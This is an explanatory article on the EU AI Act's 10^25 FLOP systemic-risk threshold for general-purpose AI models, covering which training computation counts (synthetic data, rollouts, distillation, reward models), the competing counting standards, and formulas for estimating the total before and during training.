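# How developers of general-purpose AI models can monitor training runs against approaching systemic-risk thresholds

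## The thresholds and why developers must watch for them

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into other companies' products. Developers who put such models on the EU market must document them (with some exceptions for open-source releases), keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

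The amount of computation used in training is the only test for membership of that smaller group that a developer can apply with simple arithmetic. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations. The further duties start when a model crosses it, whether or not the developer has noticed, so anyone training a model with roughly that much computation needs to know both how much the model has used so far and what the final total will be.

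### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed set of arithmetic operations that combine them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out close to random. The developer splits text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced them. Pre-training repeats this step across trillions of tokens.

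Every addition or multiplication during training counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a small model can take more computation than a large one. In an example from the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^23.

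FLOP measures the total number of operations, while engineers give speed in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its peak speed. At that rate, one chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Developers reach it in weeks or months by running thousands of chips at once.

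Most of that work has traditionally gone into pre-training, the large first run on broad data that builds a model's general abilities. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is all the training that follows. In fine-tuning, the model learns from selected examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts at a task, called rollouts. A person, a program or another model scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore uses computation to generate text as well as to learn from it.

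The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the model's parameters at that moment. Engineers restart from a checkpoint when hardware fails. Evaluators can also test a checkpoint while the run continues, which lets the developer see what the model can do before training ends.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats all these stages as work on a single model. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run starts and includes everything the same developer later does to the model, before or after release, so a new version number on the same base does not reset the compute count.

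### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact.

Nobody can measure a model's high-impact capabilities directly. The Act refers to suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, and leaves the European Commission to specify them in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that does not require amending the Act. The Commission had not yet done so when the guidelines came out in July 2025. In the meantime, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption for a particular model but has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the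 case.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. It weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the training computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and its reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having high reach.

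The main difference for a developer monitoring a training run is when the duties begin. After a designation on these criteria, they begin when the Commission informs the developer, so the developer cannot miss the date. The duties begin automatically if the model crosses 10^25 FLOP. If the developer doesn't report the crossing, the duties still run from that day, the Commission can still designate the model, and the developer can be fined for failing to notify.

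The capability route also combines a moving standard with a fixed number. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition sets no fixed level, and the European Commission expects the level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. A model could therefore meet the definition one year and fall short of it the next. The figure of 10^25 stays the same until the Commission amends it, even as training computation grows. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year since 2010, which amounts to a factor of 64 in three years.

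A model trained with somewhat more than 10^25 FLOP falls under the presumption even though it may be far less capable than the most advanced models. A model below the threshold may also match the most advanced ones. The wording of Article 51 puts that model in the systemic-risk class, because the condition is about capabilities and computation only creates a presumption. Yet its developer doesn't have to notify the Commission, which ties notification to the presumption. Under the Act, such a model is instead brought in by designation.

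### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

The 10^25 line is a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without human help. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute thresholds to identify models that deserve a closer look, because compute is easy to measure and forecast but a poor proxy for risk. It recommends using capability thresholds to decide whether a developer needs more safeguards before going ahead, because capabilities are more closely linked to harm.

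They add a third kind, the risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable in AI to base decisions on them alone. They recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept, work out which capabilities would exceed that level, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds. Some companies had already adopted capability thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties particular capabilities to particular safety measures.

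Developers have to monitor compute and capability thresholds differently. A run's total compute only goes up, and a developer who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can estimate the total months ahead. A capability can be measured only once there is a model to test, and the result depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring the capability out. Capabilities also may not grow at the same steady rate as compute.

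### How compute thresholds entered the law

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Companies developing models above it had to notify the US government, describe how they protected the models' weights (their parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

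By then the EU had adopted the AI Act, which set a threshold ten times lower. The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July and its guidelines on 18 July, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a law firm's summary. The Code is voluntary and describes measures developers can use to show compliance. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on their interpretation of the Act. They also introduced a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, not that it poses systemic risk.

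After the order was revoked, individual US states passed their own laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models above 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue of more than $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because Europe's threshold is lower, a developer can be subject to all of the systemic-risk duties there for a model that neither state's law covers.

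The Commission had no power to enforce the European duties during their first year, but gained it on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit when turnover exceeds €500 million, as it does for the largest developers. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission can also cut a company off from the EU market, and that the reinforcement of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, amounts to 38 people.

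The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems such as recruitment software, but not the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. That power took effect on 2 August, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms.

The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding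 duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about compute use.

### The argument over compute as a proxy

A threshold on computation regulates an input, although the concern is about the resulting model. The main defence of this approach is that developers can estimate the computation before training begins, because they have to reserve the chips, whereas capability tests require a model to test. Heim and Koessler add that the figure is easy to calculate and that outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out the chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. Computation also rises with the cost of training, so the threshold places the burden on developers with large budgets and spares small ones.

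Computation thresholds matter because computation is connected with ability. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which researchers have measured across many training runs. As the computation used in pre-training rises, the model's average error in predicting text (its "loss") falls along a fairly smooth curve, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks that people care about. According to Heim and Koessler, this relationship also makes the threshold hard to dodge, since a developer who uses less computation to stay below it will generally end up with a weaker model.

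Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticized the use of compute thresholds to regulate AI in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that lawmakers who rely on it overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model will be able to do at a given scale. Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger predecessors, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024), which outperformed Falcon 180B (2023) with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

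That comparison overstates the saving a little, because computation depends on training tokens as well as parameters. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the gap in computation is about five to one. Still, a fivefold saving in roughly a year is a serious problem for a threshold fixed in statute. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows a similar saving close to the EU threshold. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training. That is a third of the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek reported that the model was comparable with the leading closed models of the day.

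Techniques applied after pre-training weaken the connection further. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that better prompting, access to tools and fine-tuning can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, has a similar effect, and the Commission's guidelines don't count the large model's own training toward the small model's total.

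Heim and Koessler concede much of this, but they argue that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a compute threshold. In their view, it should only select models for scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny should determine which safeguards a developer needs. They also argue that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust the threshold, and that other measures can supplement it, such as capability tests or the number of users.

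The reply answers the objection that compute cannot measure danger, because compute is used only to select models for further scrutiny. It is less convincing for models that need scrutiny but fall below the threshold. Selecting too many models creates some unnecessary paperwork, but the scrutiny that follows can correct the mistake. A missed model gets no such scrutiny, so in the EU the correction depends on the Commission or its scientific panel noticing the model, most likely after release, when tests and user numbers are available. The case for compute is therefore strong for comparing models of the same generation, where more computation usually means more ability, but it weakens every year that the threshold stays the same.

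It is unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower it. But the same progress allows more companies, including smaller ones, to cross the threshold with models that may turn out to be harmless, which is a reason to raise it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months.

The EU counts computation from both pre-training and post-training towards its threshold. Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the computation and, except for one small robotics model, at most about 14%. Because the EU includes post-training, developers can cross the threshold unexpectedly. They plan pre-training months ahead but often decide how much post-training to do only after seeing how the model performs. A model that finishes pre-training at 9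 × 10^24 FLOP needs only about 11% more computation to reach the threshold, and one long round of reinforcement learning can add that much.

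## Which computation counts towards the total

Before adding up a model's computation, a developer has to decide where the model begins and ends, and then which operations to count. The AI Act gives little detail on either. It refers to "cumulative" computation, and one of its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to include. The European Commission's guidelines contain the detailed rules, mostly in their annex.

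### One model, many versions

The count covers the model's lifecycle, from the start of the large pre-training run through all the developer's later work, including any done by contractors on its behalf. Smaller, earlier experimental runs don't start the count. The Commission chose such a broad unit because it found it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, now that developers distill, compress and merge models in so many ways.

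Suppose a hypothetical base model has used 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of pre-training, including the computation that generated some of its training text. The developer uses another 0.5 × 10^24 to fine-tune it into a chat assistant, then releases it at 9.2 × 10^24, below the threshold. Six months later, the developer uses 1.2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning to improve the assistant's reasoning and sells the result under a new name. The Commission still considers this one model, so its total is now 10.4 × 10^24 FLOP and it has exceeded the threshold after release.

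The answer is less clear when versions branch. Suppose the developer had applied the reinforcement learning to the base model instead of the assistant. The assistant would have used 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the reasoning version 9.9 × 10^24, both below 10^25. The lifecycle rule still makes them one model, and adding up every branch gives 10.4 × 10^24, which is above 10^25. But the Commission also wants developers to count computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the assistant's fine-tuning did not contribute to those of the reasoning version. The annex has no instruction for parallel branches, so a developer would be safer using the higher figure.

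By contrast, the 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, proposes treating variants of one base model as separate models when counting computation. If several variants exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. This reduces paperwork, but developers would never have to report a family whose members each stay just below the threshold.

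### What the Commission counts

The general rule is to count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission thought an exhaustive list would be unworkable because training methods change too quickly. Its lists are therefore examples, and developers have to apply the general rule to anything not listed.

Every pass through the data that updates the model's parameters counts towards the total, whether it happens in pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Commission counts only these passes towards the much lower figure of 10^23 FLOP, which indicates that a model is general-purpose. For the systemic-risk threshold, it also counts other computation that improved the model. The same model can therefore have two correct totals, and a developer needs to know which one a form or contract refers to.

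Synthetic data is training material produced by an AI model, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the data is not publicly accessible, the developer has to count the computation used to generate it, including any samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10. The computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find those 10. Epoch AI, a research organization, reports in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) that generating data for the model phi-4 took about 25% of its pre-training budget, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

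Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), outside experts writing for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, disagree with this rule. Their study, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommends leaving out reusable synthetic data altogether. They argue that a stored data set can train any number of models, so producing it is closer to collecting text than to training a particular model. They also object that the count depends on how selective the developer is. Producing one training example takes ten times as much compute if it is the best of 100 attempts instead of the best of 10.

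That last objection is weaker than it looks, because a more selective developer normally gets better data for the extra computation, and so a better model. The argument about reuse is stronger, but the law's recital names synthetic data generation as an activity to count, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. As worded, the rule also covers private synthetic data that a developer buys from someone else, but the seller may not disclose how much computation went into it.

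When developers average the parameters of several trained models, or start a new model from the parameters of an old one, the computation used to produce those parameters also counts towards the total. Otherwise a developer could split one training run in two and report only the second half.

Erben and colleagues mostly agree with the Commission. For merged models that share a base, they would count the base once and add the separate training of each branch. They disagree with the Commission about mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many specialized sub-networks and use only a few at a time. If a developer assembles one from ten existing models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission's wording gives a total of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, for a total of 10^25 FLOP, because they think the combination uses existing abilities and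 doesn't necessarily create new ones. They admit that a developer could hide computation this way, but they knew of no evidence that anyone did and would revisit the rule if such evidence appeared.

### What it leaves out

The Commission's list of exclusions mixes sound principle with convenience.

The case for exclusion is strongest for recomputation. When a model processes a batch of text, it produces intermediate results called activations, which the training software needs again to work out how to adjust the parameters. Storing activations takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete them and calculate them a second time, which gives exactly the same numbers. If the second calculation counted, two identical models could have different totals because one developer had less memory. The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation for this reason.

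Computation used purely for diagnostic work, such as capability tests and red-teaming, also does not count towards the total. This work does not change the model, and counting it would penalize developers who test more. But if the developer trains the model on transcripts from a red-teaming exercise, the computation used to generate them counts, as it does for other synthetic data.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) goes further and proposes letting developers exclude any activity that only reduces risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, if they can justify the claim to an auditor. Erben and colleagues advise against judging techniques by their purpose, because safety training can also make a model more capable and the two effects are hard to separate. Under the Commission's rules, fine-tuning counts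 regardless of its purpose because it updates the model's parameters.

Compute spent on experiments that only teach the staff something does not count either. The Commission's examples are research that leads to a more efficient training technique and failed attempts at generating synthetic data. This exclusion makes sense because one experiment may improve every model a company builds afterwards, and a competitor who read about the same technique in a published paper would have nothing to count. Its weakness is that a developer who keeps ten of 100 generated samples must count the compute for all 100, while one who keeps none can call the batch a failed experiment and count nothing.

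The exclusion of public synthetic data is convincing for text from the open web, where nobody can reliably tell which pages a model wrote. It is much less convincing when the developer generated the data itself and then published it, because the developer can look up how much compute that took. The invented model's total includes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for private synthetic data. As the exclusion is worded, posting that data online would lower the total from 10.4 × 10^24 to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the model. Casper and colleagues suggest exempting free public resources in general, but still counting those that the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

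Reward models are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the main model's attempts, and a value function estimates how well an attempt is likely to turn out. The Commission excludes the training of both. Developers usually keep these models to themselves, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of an auxiliary model's training ends up as ability in the main one. Yet the quality of the scores largely determines what reinforcement learning can achieve. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This computation would count under the general rule, so the exclusion rests almost entirely on the difficulty of attribution. The exclusion also covers only the training of a reward model, and running one to score millions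 of attempts remains subject to the general rule.

### Rollouts, low precision and abandoned branches

Rollouts, the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, appear on neither of the Commission's lists, but they almost certainly count towards the total. The model learns from them, they are not public, and the rule on synthetic data already covers material that a model generates for training, including what the developer discards. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion by asking whether a computation produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Rollouts do, because they reflect what the model can and cannot yet do, and they would be much less useful for training a different model.

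Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, because the system searched through many possible continuations. Learning from the move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. The imbalance is smaller for language models, but the share of reinforcement learning has grown. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took about 20% of the computation for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and say they would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

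The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A chip can perform roughly twice as many operations per second if it stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, but this only shortens the run and doesn't change the total. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends counting operations equally. The reason is that precision has little effect on how well the model performs. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

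More radical designs are a problem for this rule. BitNet, an experimental type of language model, replaces most multiplications with far simpler operations on one-bit parameters. Erben and colleagues suggest that its count could be about 38 times lower than the usual formula gives, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would be counted as about 2.6 × 10^23. However, they derive this factor from energy savings, which don't measure the number of operations, and the adjustment is hard to reconcile with their advice to count all operations equally. It is also unclear whether integer operations count towards the European threshold, which mentions only floating-point ones. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, expressly counts both.

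Opinions differ more on whether to count abandoned branches than on anything else except distillation. An abandoned branch is a version of the model that the developer trains for a while and then drops. The Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues exclude these branches because nothing from them enters the final parameters. The Commission doesn't mention them by name, but a branch from which the engineers learned only what to avoid fits its exclusion for experiments.

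It fits less well if the developer trains four versions in parallel and releases the best. The three rejected versions are then like the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example, which count because the selection depended on them. Nobody has explained why rejected models should be treated differently. Casper and colleagues would count the rejected versions, because a developer could otherwise make a project look smaller by labelling part of it as discarded. Their concern is reasonable here, but less so for a run that crashed or a design that didn't work, where the extra computation added no ability.

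### The distillation gap

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" model. Developers often train the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which contain more information than the finished text. The student can therefore reach a given level of ability with much less training of its own. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the computation used to train the teacher.

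The student's training counts. Running the teacher to produce the training signals should count too, either under the general rule or, where the teacher generates private text, under the rule on synthetic data. But the Commission excludes the computation used to train the teacher, which is usually by far the largest amount. If the invented model's synthetic data came from a teacher that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the developer would count the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate the data but not the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher.

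Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole" and think it would undermine any standard that leaves it open. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the company's stronger R1 model. V3's widely quoted training budget of $6 million leaves out the computation that went into R1. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting the computation used to train teacher models, but the final version excludes it.

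The annex gives no reason for the exclusion, but there is a sensible one. A company may distill one large teacher into a dozen students, some small enough to run on a phone. If the teacher's 3 × 10^25 FLOP counted towards each student's total, all of them would fall under the presumption of systemic risk, although most would be far weaker than the leading models. Counting only a share of the teacher's training compute would be fairer, but Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can calculate that share, because there is no established way to convert a gain in capability into an amount of compute.

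The argument works well for small students but badly for large ones. A student trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of its own and an excellent teacher may come close to the best models available. The threshold is meant to catch such models, but in this case it would be up to the Commission to designate the model.

The guidelines' section on lifecycles may partly close the gap. It mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, and concludes that "model" should be understood broadly. A student distilled by the teacher's own developer could then be a later stage of the same model and share its classification. The annex seems to allow for this, since the exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", but it doesn't explain when a parent and a student coincide. Until the Commission explains this, a developer who distills its own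 systemic-risk model should not assume that a low compute count exempts the student from that classification.

### One model, five totals

The invented model illustrates how much the total depends on the choice of standard. Here is all the computation that went into the model and its teacher, in units of 10^24 FLOP. Each standard's total leaves out any item on which that standard has no clear rule.

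| Activity | Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Private synthetic data, all samples | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | no rule | no rule | 1.5 |
| Updates in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Rollouts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | no rule | 0.6 | 0.6 |
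| Training the reward model | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no rule | 0.2 |
| Abandoned branch | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no rule | 1.0 |
| Training the teacher | 30.0 | 0 | 0 | no rule | no rule | 30.0 |
| **Total** | **41.6** | **10.4** | **8.9** | **8.3** | **8.9** | **41.6** |

The model exceeds 10^25 FLOP only under the Commission's rules and those of Casper and colleagues. Under the Commission's rules, it does so only because rejected samples count towards the total. If the developer kept one sample in ten and counted only those, the total would fall to about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply.

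The standards differ because they have different aims. The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that would have to do the counting, and it offers a technical convention for the training run itself. It also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Casper and colleagues, who work at MIT, Stanford and the Future of Life Institute, want to prevent gaming, so they start from all the computation the developer used and allow a few exemptions, each justified in an itemized report. They would also add a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can trade computation for money. For example, machine-generated data takes more computation but less money than human-written data.

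Erben and colleagues aim for a rule that survives new training methods without requiring too much monitoring. They let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques as long as these add up to less than 20% of the total. They base this figure on the error in compute estimates. The two usual estimation methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and taking their geometric mean reduces the discrepancy to a factor of about 1.18, which they rounded up to 20%. They consider omissions of this size acceptable because thresholds are set in powers of ten. However, close to a threshold, the allowance can determine whether a model appears to have crossed it. For example, if the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a model with a true total of 11 × 10^24 FLOP and 18% of it untracked would appear to be below the threshold, at 9 × 10^24.

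SB 53 has the shortest definition. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. It contains nothing on synthetic data, distillation or discarded work. This matters less for now to a developer of the invented model, which stays below the 10^26 threshold even when its teacher's computation is counted. A developer with ten times the budget would have to interpret the statute with little guidance. It also could not simply copy its European figure into its Californian records, because a total that is correct under one law may be too high or too low under the other.

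### Epoch AI's objections

Epoch AI's main complaint is that a sum treats all computation as equally useful, so better rules about what to include would not satisfy it. It wrote its critique with policy writers from Google DeepMind, a developer that the thresholds affect. OpenAI's o1 probably started from the same base as GPT-4o and then received additional training in reasoning, which Epoch AI estimates took less than 10% of the base's pre-training computation. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks that using the same computation for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

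The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI has not published o1's training computation or confirmed its base model. Training also didn't produce the whole gain, since o1 spends more time on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is stronger evidence because the company reported more. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much computation as pre-training.

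The objection that rules overlook whole categories of computation applies only partly to the EU. Epoch AI acknowledges that the EU counts the generation of synthetic data, but is right that it does not count the training of teacher models and reward models. Epoch AI also points to newer practices that are hard to classify. For the Chinese model Kimi K2, for example, other models generated entire practice environments with tools, tasks and scoring rules. Generating these environments ought to count under the Commission's general rule, but the annex has no closely similar example.

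Epoch AI also argues that what a model can do in practice depends on the software around it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can do far more than the model alone because it has access to tools and files. Training computation does not measure these added abilities, and no change to the counting rules could make it do so.

The closest thing to a reply comes from Erben and colleagues, who were answering similar criticism from Sara Hooker. (Two of them, Alexander Erben and Jaime Sevilla, also commented on Epoch AI's article before publication.) Like Heim and Koessler, they expect regulators to adjust the threshold as methods improve, and they rely on the Commission to designate dangerous models that fall below it. In their view, a threshold for developers does not cover extra computation at the time of use unless the developer builds the technique into training.

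Epoch AI doubts that adjusting the threshold is enough, because the mix of training methods is changing along with their efficiency. A lower threshold would catch a model with a small base and a lot of reasoning training, but also many ordinary models with the same total compute. Counting each reinforcement learning operation as several pre-training operations would address this directly, but it would require an exchange rate that probably varies with the strength of the base model and that nobody has measured reliably. Epoch AI suggests keeping compute thresholds and combining them with capability tests and rules that apply to whole companies. In its own published estimates, it still adds pre-training and post-training compute with equal weight and leaves out compute used for synthetic data.

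## Estimating the total before training starts

A developer has to reserve its chips before training begins. The EU's lawmakers concluded from this, in a recital of the AI Act, that developers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

The Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. It doesn't directly require an estimate, but the Commission concludes from this rule in its guidelines that developers should estimate a model's cumulative computation before the large pre-training run starts, because they allocate chips before then. If the estimate meets the threshold, they should notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. Otherwise, they should closely monitor actual and expected computation during training and for the rest of the model's life.

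Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. They infer this from how companies plan expensive projects, since few publish their schedules. The inference is more convincing for pre-training than for the total, which also includes any synthetic data that counts and post-training that the developer may not have settled yet.

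### Counting operations from the model's design

One way to estimate the computation, C, needs only the number of parameters, P, and the number of tokens the model will process in training, D:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

The factor of six comes from the arithmetic inside the model. In a typical layer, each parameter connects one input to one output. The model multiplies the input by the parameter and adds the result to the output's running sum, which takes two operations. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore has a million parameters and needs about two million operations per token. A forward pass, which runs one token through the whole model, takes about 2 · P operations.

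Training then needs a backward pass, which traces the prediction error back through the layers. At each layer, the software calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. It also calculates how much each input contributed, so that it can continue with the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes about 4 · P operations per token. Together, the two passes take 6 · P. Generating text needs no backward pass, so it takes only 2 · P per token.

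Some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as a single operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, counts them as two, to match how chipmakers usually state chip speed. A developer whose software counts them as one would record half the correct total.

Another easy mistake is to set D to the size of the data set. One model in the Commission's annex had 2.6 billion parameters and a data set of only 61 billion tokens, but it was trained on that data 164 times, so it processed about 10 trillion tokens and used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting each token once would have made the total too low by a factor of 164.

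Some parameters require no arithmetic. With the embedding table, for example, the model only looks up the list of numbers that represents each token. If there are 100,000 possible tokens and 10,000 numbers for each, the table has a billion parameters. That is less than 1% of a model with 120 billion parameters, though the embedding table can be a large part of a small model. The Frontier Model Forum includes embeddings among the details developers may ignore within its 5% allowance.

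### Where the simple formula fails

The formula is not quite accurate because it assumes that every token takes the same amount of compute, however long the text is. A token late in a long document takes more compute, even though the model has the same number of parameters. This is because attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it, has to compare the later token with more tokens.

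Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, shows how large the simple formula's error can be. Meta trained it mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and used sequences of 131,000 tokens for about 5% of the training. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues. They recommend the simple formula in most cases and a more detailed one when training happens mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens.

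The Commission's annex has a test for when attention is negligible, but it doesn't work as written. It treats attention as negligible if the model's number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, the threshold is about 11,000 parameters, so any commercial model would pass. The annex cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues instead compare the input length with the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. By their rule, attention increases compute by a fraction roughly equal to the input length divided by twelve times the width. In a model with a width of 12,000, the increase is about 6% for inputs of 8,000 tokens and about 90% for inputs of 131,000.

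The mistake can be much larger for mixture-of-experts models. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, those the model uses for a given token, and so does Epoch AI. The annex defines P as the total number of parameters, but it gives the formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is calculated from its 37 billion active parameters. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, six times the EU threshold.

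### Estimating from chips and time

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips and L is the length of the run in seconds. H is the peak theoretical speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieves. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the cluster mixes types of chip, H is the average of their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type.

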